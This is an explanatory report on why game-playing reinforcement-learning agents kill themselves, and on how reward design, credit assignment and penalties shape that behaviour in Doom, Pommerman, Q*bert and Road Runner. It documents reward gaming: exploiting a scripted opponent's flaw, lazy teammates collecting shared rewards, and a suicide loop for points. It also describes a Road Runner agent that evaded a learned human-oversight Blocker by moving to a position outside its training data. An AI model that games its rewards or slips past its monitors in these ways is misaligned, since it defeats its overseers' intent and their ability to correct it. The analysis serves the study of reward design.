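The human players lost 29% of their lives to their own rockets, and the agent Arnold lost 8%. A high self-kill rate is therefore weak evidence of a faulty reward. Without any self-kills, Arnold would still have won, but by 8 to 5.5 instead of 7.5 to 2.3.

The comparison may not hold for strong players, since Lample and Chaplot describe these people as average humans. One of the competition's organisers could consistently beat all the 2017 agents by a considerable margin, although it took some effort and concentration. Wydmuch and colleagues don't report how often this player died by their own rockets. A person can also make the same mistake because of slow reactions, while an agent can make it because its reward makes the risk worth taking.

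The competition tables don't show how much the rewards contributed to self-kills. Clyde killed itself far more often than F1, although Clyde's reward singled out self-kills and F1's didn't. The agents also differed in how their rewards treated lost health and in the opponents they trained against. Any of these differences could be responsible, so the comparison doesn't show whether an explicit penalty for self-kills works. A proper test would train the same agent twice, changing only that penalty, but nobody retrained an entrant this way.

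### The 2018 competition

In 2018 the organisers replaced the rocket-only track with a race through single-player levels and kept a multiplayer track on unknown maps. According to AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* (2018), 33 teams submitted 152 agents. The best three played against Arnold4, YanShi and IntelAct, agents from earlier years, on ten new maps. Marv2in, by Marvin's designer Ben Bell, won with 342 frags, followed by AWM with 246 and CVFighter with 234. The three older agents scored between 95 and 128.

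The definition of a frag hadn't changed. AIcrowd's rules still forbade crouching but didn't mention a respawn delay. Poznan University of Technology published only frag counts with the results and promised detailed statistics for later, so the scores include self-kills but don't show how many there were.

On the second map, Arnold4 scored −4 and IntelAct −2, which is possible only if each killed itself more often than it killed others. The other four agents scored between 8 and 21. Arnold4 must have killed itself at least four times on that map, after no self-kills in 100 minutes on five maps the year before. Avoiding self-kills on one set of maps evidently didn't mean that an agent had learned to avoid them in general.

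### Self-kills in recent research

Sun and Zhang, who designed Gunner, report kills, deaths and self-kills separately, which is unusual in recent research. They compared their six agents in a rocket-launcher arena with eight enemies and a pool of magma. The figures are averages per 15-minute match. DQN is the basic learning method without a memory, and the others use larger or more elaborate networks.

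| Agent | Kills | Self-kills | Deaths | Frag count | Self-kills per minute | Self-kills per 100 kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunner | 345 | 33 | 119 | 312 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Gunner without noisy networks | 325 | 31 | 129 | 294 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Rainbow | 310 | 26 | 126 | 284 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| DRQN | 274 | 20 | 130 | 254 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Transformer | 261 | 24 | 126 | 237 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| DQN | 114 | 23 | 98 | 91 | 1.5 | 20.2 |

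Gunner killed itself more than twice as often per minute as the average competition agent of 2016 or 2017, but far less often per kill. It killed about 23 enemies a minute, compared with 5 for F1 in 2016, so its opponents were probably much easier. Separate columns for kills and self-kills let a reader distinguish an agent that kills itself often because it is very active from one that is careless.

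Kills alone, frags, kills minus deaths and the K/D ratio all rank the six agents in the same order. Sun and Zhang chose frags as their main measure so that an agent would kill as much as possible while keeping its deaths low, especially self-kills. But frags subtract only self-kills, so Gunner's 86 deaths to enemies did not lower its score.

Other recent work uses scores in which a self-kill is harder to see, or makes no difference. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) set both ViZDoom's built-in death penalty and its reward for staying alive to zero for its deathmatch agents. *GameWAM* (2026), which presents a model for playing video games, gives its ViZDoom results as the average reward per episode on each of four maps, which can't be separated into kills and deaths.

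*Player-1* (2026) tested an agent on ten ViZDoom maps, including the single-player Deathmatch scenario. A kill there earns 1 to 10 points, depending on the type of enemy, with no deduction listed for dying. An agent that blows itself up in Deathmatch therefore keeps its score and loses only the points it might have earned in the time left. On Defend the Center and Defend the Line, a kill earns one point and a death subtracts one.

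Studies of team games often report deaths but not who caused them. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) compared three types of agent over 3,000 episodes and recorded kills, deaths, damage, shots and health pickups, but does not list self-kills among its measures. The type with the highest kill-to-death ratio, 2.07, had the lowest team win rates against both of the others. A team that combined a language model for planning with learned fighting skills did better against it, despite a ratio of only 0.90.

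*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a set of team games for testing learning agents, does not distinguish self-kills from other deaths. In its team deathmatch, every death gives the other team one point, or two if the agent began the step in which it died inside its own team's "Red Zone". At the end, each member of the winning team receives a reward of 1 and each member of the losing team receives −1. A self-kill therefore carries no special penalty, and an agent gains nothing by killing itself to deny an opponent the kill.

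## Self-kills and team rewards in Pommerman

In Pommerman, a four-player game based on Bomberman, the only weapon is a bomb that can kill its owner as easily as anyone else. An agent that keeps blowing itself up can't switch to a safer weapon, as it often can in Doom, and it needs bombs even to get out of its starting corner. Agents trained on the game have stopped using bombs altogether, won because their opponents blew themselves up, and shared in team wins to which they contributed nothing.

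*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) proposed the game of the same name as a benchmark for multi-agent learning. The board is an 11-by-11 grid with an agent in each corner and walls between them, some of them wooden. At each step an agent moves one square, stays put or places a bomb, which explodes ten steps later and sends flames along its row and column. The flames burn wooden walls, kill any agent they touch and set off other bombs. At first an agent can have only one bomb on the board at a time, and its flames reach one square in each direction. Burning a wooden wall may uncover an item that allows the agent more bombs at once, lengthens their flames or lets the agent kick bombs across the board.

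In the free-for-all mode, the last survivor wins. In team mode, agents in opposite corners are teammates, and a team wins once both of its opponents are dead, even if it has lost a member. A game that lasts 800 steps is a tie. Dead agents don't return, so Pommerman isn't a deathmatch, and it has no frag count. Agents get the basic reward only at the end of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

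In early tests, two standard learning methods could not play successfully against SimpleAgent, the hand-written opponent supplied with the game, unless they had a shaped reward and very large batches of experience. One reason, according to Resnick and colleagues, is that placing a bomb is highly correlated with losing, although an agent has to master bombs to win. They warned that agents could settle on never placing any. Agents that learned by imitating SimpleAgent matched its win rate of about 20% in free-for-all games, which suggests that a network can represent the skill but has trouble discovering it.

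### How often a random bomb kills its owner

*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) calculates the probability that an agent exploring at random kills itself after placing a bomb. Once the agent has placed its only bomb, it picks at random from five moves (up, down, left, right or stay) at each of the next nine steps. That gives 5⁹, or 1,953,125, equally likely paths, and the probability of a self-kill is the share of them that end in the flames.

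Nobody has to list the paths one by one. An agent can be on square p after t moves only if it was on p or a neighbouring square one move earlier, so the number of paths to p is

N(p, t) = N(p, t − 1) + sum of N(q, t − 1) over the neighbouring squares q

On an empty board without a bomb, a random walker can reach five squares with its first move, each by one path. After two moves, 5 of the 25 possible paths end on the starting square, more than on any other. A random walker therefore tends to stay near its starting square, which in this case holds a bomb.

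Pommerman requires two corrections, because a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is and an agent that has stepped off its bomb can't step back onto it. If walls block d of the four neighbouring squares, (d + 1)ᵗ paths never leave the bomb. With two sides blocked, as in a corner, these make up (3/5)⁹, or 1%, of all paths. With three sides blocked, as in a dead end, they make up (4/5)⁹, or 13%.

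On a typical starting board, the four agents had self-kill probabilities of 0.38, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.46. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) maps where these deaths occur. In one corner, the agent is still on its bomb with probability 0.01 and on each of the two squares beside it with probability 0.18. The square diagonal to the bomb is safe and two moves away, but the agent ends up there only a fifth of the time.

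The risk of a self-kill depends heavily on the surroundings. It is lowest, at 0.16, in the middle of an empty board. The worst case is a corridor where the agent places a long-range bomb at the closed end. The agent then needs nine correct moves in a row to escape, so only one path in 5⁹ is safe, and a random agent would survive about once in two million attempts.

An agent also has to place several bombs per game. If each one kills it with probability x, the probability that it has killed itself by the k-th bomb is

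1 − (1 − x)ᵏ

| Risk per bomb | After 1 bomb | After 3 bombs | After 8 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.16 (empty board) | 16% | 41% | 75% |
| 0.40 (typical start) | 40% | 78% | 98% |

Gao and colleagues consider it fairly common for an agent to need eight bombs to clear a path to the opponents. An agent lucky enough to survive all eight still gets no reward, because the win comes only when the opponents are dead.

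These figures describe an agent at the start of training, before it has learned to walk away from a bomb. They also leave out deaths after the moment of the explosion. Flames last two steps, and a random agent may walk into them, so the true risk is somewhat higher.

### Why agents give up bombs

A small calculation shows how strong the pull towards passivity is. Suppose that it takes eight bombs to win and that an agent always wins if it survives them. With a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, an agent that uses bombs receives on average

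2(1 − x)⁸ − 1

At a risk of 40% per bomb, the expected reward is −0.97, while an agent that hides in its corner until time runs out receives 0. Using bombs is better only if the risk falls below about 8% per bomb, but an agent that has stopped placing bombs gets no practice escaping them.

Pommerman's simulator counts ties as losses, but this only partly removes the incentive to hide, because hiding still postpones the loss. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, a loss at step 800 is worth −0.45 at the start of the game, while a self-kill in the first dozen steps is worth −0.99. An agent that has never seen a win therefore still prefers to hide.

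Pommerman's reward is sound, because the policy that maximises it places bombs, escapes from them and wins, as the designers want. Agents still stop using bombs, even though there is no penalty for placing them, whereas Arnold stopped shooting under a penalty its designers had added for using ammunition.

In *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018) redesigned the agent's choices to avoid this outcome. Their agent, Navocado, was the top learning agent in the team competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference. It chose one of the board's 121 squares as a destination instead of choosing a direction, and a route-finding program worked out the next step. Its only other choice was to place a bomb. An agent choosing evenly at random would therefore place a bomb on one step in 122 instead of one in six, giving it far more time to escape each one.

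Peng and colleagues also began training Navocado with a discount factor of 0.5 and gradually raised it. At 0.5, an explosion ten steps in the future carries about a thousandth of its full weight, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid placing a bomb but a strong reason to move when one is about to go off. Peng and colleagues observed that low factors favoured reactive skills such as escaping, and that escaping was the first skill Navocado learned.

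Agents that did not learn early on to place bombs beside wooden walls never learned to do so, even after the researchers returned the discount factor to its initial value. They could still learn advanced skills later, such as kicking bombs.

An earlier method, Backplay, shortened the task instead. Peng and colleagues describe it as starting the agent near the end of a recorded game, then from progressively earlier points. In the formula above, k is small at first, so an untrained agent has a fair chance of winning. Resnick and colleagues report that agents trained this way learned to place bombs and kick them at opponents, which novice human players don't attempt.

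### Removing the fatal moves

Gao and colleagues wrote a program that removes unsafe moves before the agent chooses. For each move, the program counts how many steps the agent would then need to reach a square outside the range of every bomb. It deletes the move if the bombs would go off before the agent could get there. This leaves nearly every move on open ground but only the step towards the exit in the corridor.

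The program assumes that bombs and opponents stay still and that squares the agent can't see are walls. If the whole board is visible and only the agent moves, the program never rules out the best move. But a move it permits can still be fatal if an opponent kicks a bomb.

Gao and colleagues tested the program by training agents against opponents that never moved or placed bombs. The learner only had to clear wood, walk up to the opponents and blow them up within 800 steps. Both versions had the same shaped reward: 0.5 for killing an opponent, −0.5 for killing a teammate, 0.01 for burning wood or picking up an item, and 0.001 for entering a square the agent hadn't visited recently.

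Without the program, the agent didn't win a single game in five days of training, which ran for 5,000 rounds of 80 games (400,000 games in total), even though small rewards were available to guide it. With the program, the same learning method mastered the task in both modes. Both versions used the same reward, so the reward can't explain the difference.

Gao and colleagues then tested the trained agents against SimpleAgent, which they had never faced. In free-for-all, the learner won 125 of 300 games against three copies of SimpleAgent and lost 134, while a player of equal strength would win about a quarter. A team of two learners won 210 of 300 games and lost 73. These are good results for agents trained against motionless targets, although SimpleAgent tends to blow itself up.

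A program with the rules of bombs built in solved part of the problem for the agent, namely how to place bombs without dying. Once the agent could do that, it learned to hunt by itself.

### Learning from a cautious teacher

Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent learn safe moves by imitating Monte Carlo tree search, which tests moves in a simulator before choosing one. It follows a move with random play, records the result, and spends more of its trials, or rollouts, on moves that have done well so far. The search extended up to 25 steps ahead, far enough to include the explosion of a new bomb.

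The experiments used a smaller board of 8 by 8 squares and two players. Twenty-four copies of the agent played at the same time and updated a common network. In one copy, the search chose the moves, and an extra term in training pushed the network towards them:

imitation loss = −(average of log P)

Here P is the probability the network gave to the move the search chose. The other 23 copies chose their own moves and learned from reward in the usual way.

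On its own, the search was safe but ineffective. With 75 rollouts per move against a motionless opponent, it won 88 of 200 games, killed itself in 4 and tied 108. Its average reward was −0.12 because a tie counts as −1, and would have been +0.42 if ties counted as zero. Against the game's rule-based opponent it averaged −0.23, slightly better than the −0.27 of an agent that learned from reward alone.

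Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Against the motionless opponent, the combined agent learned significantly faster than one trained on reward alone, and against the rule-based opponent it also reached a better final policy. The network may have copied caution from the search and learned to attack from the reward.

Doubling the teacher's rollouts to 150 improved the search's own play, to −0.08 and −0.20, but the network learned more slowly from it. Kartal and colleagues suspect that the slower search supplied too few examples early on, when the other copies would have benefited most from them. Using three teachers worked better than using one, but using six brought no further improvement.

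Learning from reward alone failed outright for Gao and colleagues, but it had some success on this small board, where it outscored the search against the motionless opponent. With one opponent and less ground to cover, an agent probably needs fewer bombs to win, and by the formula above, using fewer bombs sharply raises its chance of surviving until it receives a reward.

### Winning through an opponent's mistake

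An agent can win in Pommerman without doing anything, because its opponents can kill themselves with their own bombs. Suppose three opponents play at random and each places up to eight bombs, with a 0.4 chance of killing itself with each one. Each opponent then has a 98% chance of killing itself, and all three do so in about 95% of games. An agent that stands in its corner collects the reward for a win nearly every time, provided nobody bombs it first.

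Learning methods make the moves that came before a reward more likely, whether or not those moves caused it. Gao and colleagues call a reward deceptive when the agent's moves did not cause it. If the agent was hiding when it received such a reward, the reward strengthens both the hiding and the habit of not placing bombs.

SimpleAgent made this a systematic problem. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) reports that it was easy to train a network that beat SimpleAgent without ever placing a bomb. The network learned to stand diagonally next to SimpleAgent, which then got stuck on a bomb it had just placed. The policy exploited a flaw in SimpleAgent's hand-written attack rules and failed against other kinds of opponent.

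Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the training. Trapping an opponent beside its own bomb is legal and wins games. Peng and colleagues list luring an opponent into its own explosion among Navocado's advanced skills, and their agent learned to kick opponents' bombs back at them more readily than it kicked its own. Gao and colleagues objected to the trick because it worked on only one opponent, and an agent that wins most of its training games that way has little incentive to learn anything else.

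They therefore trained their own agent, Skynet, against opponents that placed no bombs and so could not blow themselves up. The first kind never moved. The second, SmartRandomNoBomb, moved at random but used a filter to avoid fatal moves. Skynet came second among the learning agents in the 2018 competition.

| Opponent | Places bombs? | Skynet's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Never | About 70% |
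| SmartRandomNoBomb | Never | Under 20% |
| SimpleAgent | Yes | About 70% |
| CautiousAgent | Only when certain to kill | About 10% |

The last two rows are the most informative. CautiousAgent is identical to SimpleAgent except that it places a bomb only when the bomb is sure to kill an opponent. Skynet won 70% of its games against SimpleAgent but only 10% against CautiousAgent, counting ties as games not won. Some of the difference must come from CautiousAgent being harder to attack in other ways, but it suggests that SimpleAgent caused many of its own defeats. Win rate against SimpleAgent, a common yardstick in Pommerman research, is therefore a poor measure of fighting skill.

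Nearly all the games that Skynet didn't win against SmartRandomNoBomb, an opponent that places no bombs, ended in ties, which gave a reward of 0. Training against this opponent removed the unearned wins, but also most of the reward that the agent could learn from. Gao and colleagues partly blame the ties for slow progress. They had time for only about 1,000 rounds of 120 games and submitted the network after 955.

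A more direct remedy would be to reward the agent only for deaths it caused. Doom's code could do this because it records a killer for every death, but Pommerman doesn't show agents whose bomb went off. Even if it did, a rule based on ownership would count a self-kill when Navocado kicks an opponent's bomb back and kills its owner, although Navocado earned the kill. Gao and colleagues suggest changing the game so that it reports both who placed a bomb and who kicked it.

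### Who earned the team's win

In team mode, both teammates receive the same reward at the end of the game. Gao and colleagues describe two ways this can reinforce bad behavior. In the first, an agent kills one opponent and then blows itself up, and its teammate kills the other opponent. The first agent is then rewarded for everything it did, including killing itself. In the second, one agent kills both opponents while its teammate, which researchers call a lazy agent, waits in a corner and is rewarded for waiting.

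Skynet's shaped reward was meant to separate the two teammates' contributions. An agent received 0.5 when an opponent died and −0.5 when its teammate died. An agent that died before its team won received 0.5 at the end of the game, presumably in place of the full 1.

A surviving agent is penalized when its teammate dies, whatever the cause. If one agent blows itself up at the other end of the board, its teammate loses 0.5 for something it could neither see nor prevent. An agent also earns 0.5 when an opponent blows itself up. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward was still noisy, in that it didn't clearly separate each agent's contribution.

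Skynet avoided team kills mainly through a filter that forbade placing a bomb when the distance to the teammate, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, was less than the sum of the two agents' blast strengths. With both at the initial strength of 2, Skynet could not place a bomb within three steps of its teammate. This rule prevents most accidental team kills, but it also prevents Skynet from bombing an opponent who is about to kill the teammate.

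### Difference rewards

A more principled way to divide credit is to ask how the team would have done without a given agent. In *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019), the difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G is the team's score, z is what everyone did, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i's contribution removed. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did. Any change in its behaviour that raises Dᵢ therefore raises the team's score by the same amount, so an agent can't profit at the team's expense. Subtracting the second term also removes much of the noise that the other agents create.

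For a team of two agents, A and B, let G be the number of dead opponents minus the number of dead team members. We remove an agent's contribution by replacing that agent with one that stands still and survives, and we assume that the others play as before.

| What happens | Shared reward for the win | G | D for A | D for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kills an opponent, then itself; B kills the other | 1 each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
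| B kills both opponents; A stands still | 1 each | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A kills only itself; B kills both opponents | 1 each | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Both opponents kill themselves unaided | 1 each | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The shared reward is the same in every row. The difference reward gives nothing to the lazy agent and penalises the pointless self-kill. In the first row, A's kill and self-kill cancel out, and A would have received 1 if it had survived. In the last row, the difference reward also gives no credit for an opponent's mistake, though it would if the agent had caused the mistake, for example by trapping SimpleAgent beside its bomb.

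The result depends on how the designer defines G. If G were 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, A would receive 1 in the first row, because the team would not have won without A. A would receive the same reward if it had stayed alive, so it would have no reason to avoid the self-kill.

The second term is the hard one to calculate. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains that calculating it requires either full knowledge of the reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state and continue with a different action. In Pommerman, a bomb's effect appears ten steps later at the earliest, so the simulator would have to run for at least that long each time. Kartal and colleagues note that the game's simulator is so slow that 10,000 rollouts would take hours.

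The choice of substitute action also matters. If the substitute is "stay put", an agent standing on a bomb that is about to explode would die, so even a clumsy escape appears to help the team a great deal. One solution is to compare the agent's action with the average over all the actions it might have taken under its current policy. COMA makes a comparison of this kind using a network that estimates future returns, which avoids replaying the game.

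Difference rewards may also add up to more than the team's score. Suppose that A and B can trap an opponent only together. The team scores 1 but would score 0 if either agent were missing, so each receives 1 and the total is 2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through an example with three agents whose difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, a total of 15, although the team earned only 14. The Shapley value instead averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. It would give A and B one half each. Shapley values always add up to the team's score, but calculating them takes far more comparisons.

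Gao and colleagues wrote that difference rewards still needed testing in Pommerman. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of dividing credit among language models that solve problems as a team. It attributes the gains from difference rewards on its strictest measures to less noise from free-riding members.

Designers who can't calculate a difference reward often settle for a mixture. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI's agents for a game between teams of five, a setting called team spirit controls how much of each reward the team shares:

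reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

With τ at 0.5, an agent that earns a reward of 1 keeps 0.6, and each of its four teammates receives 0.1. Sharing gives agents a reason to help one another, but it also rewards them for good actions they had no part in, which makes it harder to learn which of their own actions were useful.

### Counting team kills in simulated air combat

None of these Pommerman experiments measured how a penalty for team kills affected the number of team kills. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulation where two aircraft fight two others and can shoot down their own partner. An agent earned between 1 and 2 for destroying an opponent and lost 2 for destroying its partner or for being shot down by an opponent. An agent that destroyed both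 an opponent and its partner therefore received a total of zero or less for the two kills. Skynet's rewards for the same two events, 0.5 and −0.5, add up to zero.

Selmonaj and colleagues compared this reward with two variants. The first also subtracted 2 from the reward of a team kill's victim, which gave each agent a reason to stay out of its partner's line of fire. Over 1,000 test games, agents killed fewer teammates but also fewer opponents, and notably more games ended in draws. The agents had become more cautious in general. Selmonaj and colleagues concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire led to better fighting, and kept the original reward.

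The second variant added half of the partner's reward to each agent's own, and it performed worst of the three. One type of aircraft was more agile and carried rockets, while the other had only a cannon with a longer range. Both types earned about the same in training under separate rewards, but with sharing, the stronger type earned more and the weaker type less. The researchers took this as a possible sign of lazy agents. The weaker aircraft could collect reward from its partner's kills without learning to make its own.

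Researchers can study this trade-off only if the game reports team kills separately. *TanksWorld* (2020) presents a game of tank battles for research on AI safety. The game reports each tank's kills of opponents, allies and neutral bystanders as three separate numbers and lets the researcher choose the weights. In the paper's example, killing an opponent adds 1, and killing an ally, killing a bystander or dying subtracts 1.

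### Postponing the penalty for death

The strongest of these learning agents for Pommerman came from a schedule of rewards. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, split the reward into two parts. The exploration part paid 0.1 for an item and 0.005 for placing a bomb, so the agent had a direct, if small, reason to use its weapon. The game part paid 1 for each dead opponent and −1 for dying or for a tie. The agent received

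reward = α × exploration part + (1 − α) × game part

α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

where x is the average number of opponents, from 0 to 2, that died per game. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so α falls as the agent improves:

| Dead opponents per game | Weight on exploration | Weight on kills and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

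A beginner that blows itself up therefore loses only the exploration rewards it might still have collected. The penalty for death is introduced gradually, once the agent has learned to kill and has a reason to accept some risk. This directly addresses the cause of weapon avoidance, which is that an agent receives the penalty long before the reward.

The agent trained first against motionless opponents, then against moving ones without bombs, and finally against opponents that placed bombs at random. It advanced each time it won 55% of its games. When it reached the second stage, its results dropped and the formula restored some of the exploration reward. An agent whose exploration reward shrank on a fixed schedule also passed the first stage in about five million steps, but it never passed the second.

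In the third stage, the agent can again receive unearned reward, because it gets 1 for a dead opponent even if the opponent killed itself. These deaths also raise x, so the formula may overestimate the agent's skill. The first two stages don't have this problem because their opponents place no bombs.

After further training against copies of itself, the agent won 98.85% of its games against SimpleAgent, 96.23% against Skynet and 88.33% against Navocado. It did much worse against six competition agents that searched ahead or communicated with their teammates, winning 30% of its games against one and less than 9% against each of the others.

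## When dying is the best move

Most of the self-kills in Doom and Pommerman were accidents or a result of using a dangerous weapon. An agent can also learn to die because dying raises its return. A self-kill that refills a gun or denies an opponent a frag helps only because the player respawns. If death ends the episode, an agent may still have a reason to die, because it stops losing reward.

### Death as an exit

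Suppose that an agent loses c at every step while it is alive and gains nothing. Dying costs D and ends the episode. If the agent stays alive forever, it loses

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

so it does better to die whenever D is less than c / (1 − γ). An agent that holds out for n steps and then dies loses

c / (1 − γ) + γⁿ × (D − c / (1 − γ))

If D is less than c / (1 − γ), this loss grows with every step the agent waits, so it should die at once. If D is greater, waiting reduces the loss, so the agent should survive as long as it can.

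F1, the Doom agent that Wu and Tian trained, lost 0.008 per action and 1 for a death, with γ at 0.99. Living on would have cost it 0.008 / 0.01 = 0.8, so this penalty alone would not have made death worthwhile even if death had ended the episode. The margin is small, though, and a slightly higher discount factor would have removed it:

| Discount factor | Loss from living on | Loss from dying | Better option |
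|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 1 | Live |
| 0.992 | 1.0 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.995 | 1.6 | 1 | Die |
| 0.999 | 8.0 | 1 | Die |

Raising γ makes a small, steady penalty add up to more, so death can become the better option even though the rewards haven't changed.

F1 lost a further 0.03 for each action that left it close to where it was. An idle agent would lose 3.8 from the two penalties together, far more than the penalty for death. But it could avoid most of that loss by walking, which would bring a smaller penalty than dying. Killing itself with a rocket would also have incurred F1's penalty for lost health.

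The sum changes once the agent earns something. If it gains r per step on average, death pays only when

c − r > D × (1 − γ)

With F1's penalties and γ at 0.999, dying is the best move only if r is below 0.007. At a reward of 1 per kill, that means fewer than one kill every 143 actions, or about every 12 seconds. Dying is therefore better for a beginner than for a skilled agent, who should stay alive, although a beginner that always dies at once gets no practice at killing.

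### The wolf and the boulder

The same thing happened to a wolf trained to catch sheep in a simple game. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from Jeff Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, lists the rewards as 10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a boulder and −0.1 for every second that passes. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to kill itself by running into the boulder, because this lost fewer points than an unsuccessful chase. The story spread widely on Chinese social media in 2021, and many people saw their own burnout in the wolf.

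Ten seconds of fruitless chasing cost as much as the boulder. Suppose that a round lasts T seconds, that the wolf catches a sheep with probability p, and that the boulder is right beside it. Counting the full time penalty even for a successful hunt, and ignoring discounting, the wolf should hunt if 10p − 0.1T is greater than −1, or

p > (T − 10) / 100

The wolf needs to succeed only one time in ten in a 20-second round, but half the time in a 60-second round. A wolf that is certain to catch a sheep should hunt even if the chase takes 109 seconds.

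ChinAI presents the story as a case of misspecification. One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep with more iterations. The arithmetic mostly supports Sdust's explanation, since the rewards favour hunting for a competent wolf, as the designers wanted. But the time penalty made the boulder attractive to an incompetent wolf. Without that penalty, hitting the boulder could only lose the wolf a point.

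ChinAI's account of this case is an English summary of a Chinese news article. It gives neither the length of a round nor the number of training runs, so readers can't tell from it how reliably the wolf chose the boulder or how much extra training the wolf needed.

### What a respawn changes

An agent that respawns at once can't escape a penalty by dying, because it loses D and then keeps losing c as before. With F1's numbers, it loses about 1.8 if it dies once and respawns, compared with 0.8 if it stays alive.

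A respawn delay restores a little of the incentive to die if the agent receives no penalty while it is dead. In ten seconds, F1 would have taken 117 actions and lost at most 117 × 0.008 = 0.94. That is less than the penalty for death, whatever the discount factor γ, but a 15-second delay could have made dying the better choice if γ was close enough to 1.

Whether an agent can avoid further losses by dying also depends on how researchers set up training. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and some researchers treat each lost life as the end of an episode. An agent that expects to lose reward can then avoid further losses in that episode by dying, even if it has lives left in the game.

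Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, argue that losing a life in most games is very different from starting again. They report that their agent averaged 1,127 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms, when losing a life didn't end the episode, and 142.5 when it did. They call the finding anecdotal, and the paper's main results table appears to give 142.5 for the opposite setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

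### Spending lives for points

When an episode continues after a death, dying can increase an agent's total score. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained an agent that scored some points at the start and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life. The agent repeated this over and over.

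Each cycle leaves the agent with the same number of lives and a higher score. The theorem of Ng and colleagues rules out such cycles for added rewards, but here the gain comes from the game's own scoring.

The training method suited such a discovery. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which doesn't assign credit to individual moves. At each iteration, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network and had each play one episode. It ranked the copies by their total score, without discounting, and combined the alterations from the top 50, giving the best the most weight. The next iteration started from the resulting network.

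Chrabaszcz and colleagues also let each episode run through all of the agent's lives so that it could learn strategies spanning several of them. If they had ended the episode at the first death, the extra life would have been worthless to the agent.

Unlike the Q*bert agent, which was rewarded for dying, the Seaquest agent trained with the same method died because it had not learned how to stay alive. It steered its submarine to the sea floor and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something, until it ran out of oxygen. It gained nothing by suffocating, and a better player would have surfaced.

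The researchers who saw the Q*bert loop documented it with a description, a series of screenshots and a video. The loop certainly happened, but they don't say what it scored or how many training runs produced it, so we don't know how often the method finds it. Their best Q*bert run averaged 263,242 points, but this evidently came from a different trick, which used a bug that brought the agent close to a million points in some games.

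### Dying to avoid the next level

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while being chased by a coyote, and loses a life if the coyote touches them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to get themselves killed at a precise moment on Level 1. Dying made them repeat part of the level, where they scored more than they could on Level 2.

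Level 2 takes a long time to master, so whether dying earns more points depends on the player's skill. Suppose, using invented figures, that repeating the end of Level 1 earns 2,000 points, while Level 2 earns a beginner 500 and an expert 5,000. The expert should stay alive, but the beginner should die unless the lost life is worth more than the 1,500 points gained. A beginner that keeps dying gets little practice on Level 2, so it may never become an expert. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, and one where a human player would never get stuck.

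The main experiment gives unusually good evidence that the agent had learned to die and was not just clumsy. The researchers wanted an agent to learn the game without losing a life on Level 1. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched and blocked any fatal move. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual trick, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no supervision. The agent had learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position differed from the examples in the Blocker's training data, so the Blocker did not intervene. Correcting mistakes in those examples and retraining the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

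The death rate had also jumped a few times earlier in training, but reward fell at the same time, so Saunders and colleagues did not count those jumps as the same trick. Comparing self-kills with reward would be useful for Doom agents too. An agent is probably gaining from its deaths if the two rise together, while self-kills that rise as reward falls are more likely to be mistakes.

A large enough penalty should remove the incentive. Saunders and colleagues tested this with an agent whose actions nobody blocked. Its penalty for dying on Level 1 was 15,000 points more than the most it could earn in an episode. The agent died much less often than one without the penalty, but its death rate did not seem to be approaching zero. At random times it got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly, for a huge loss.

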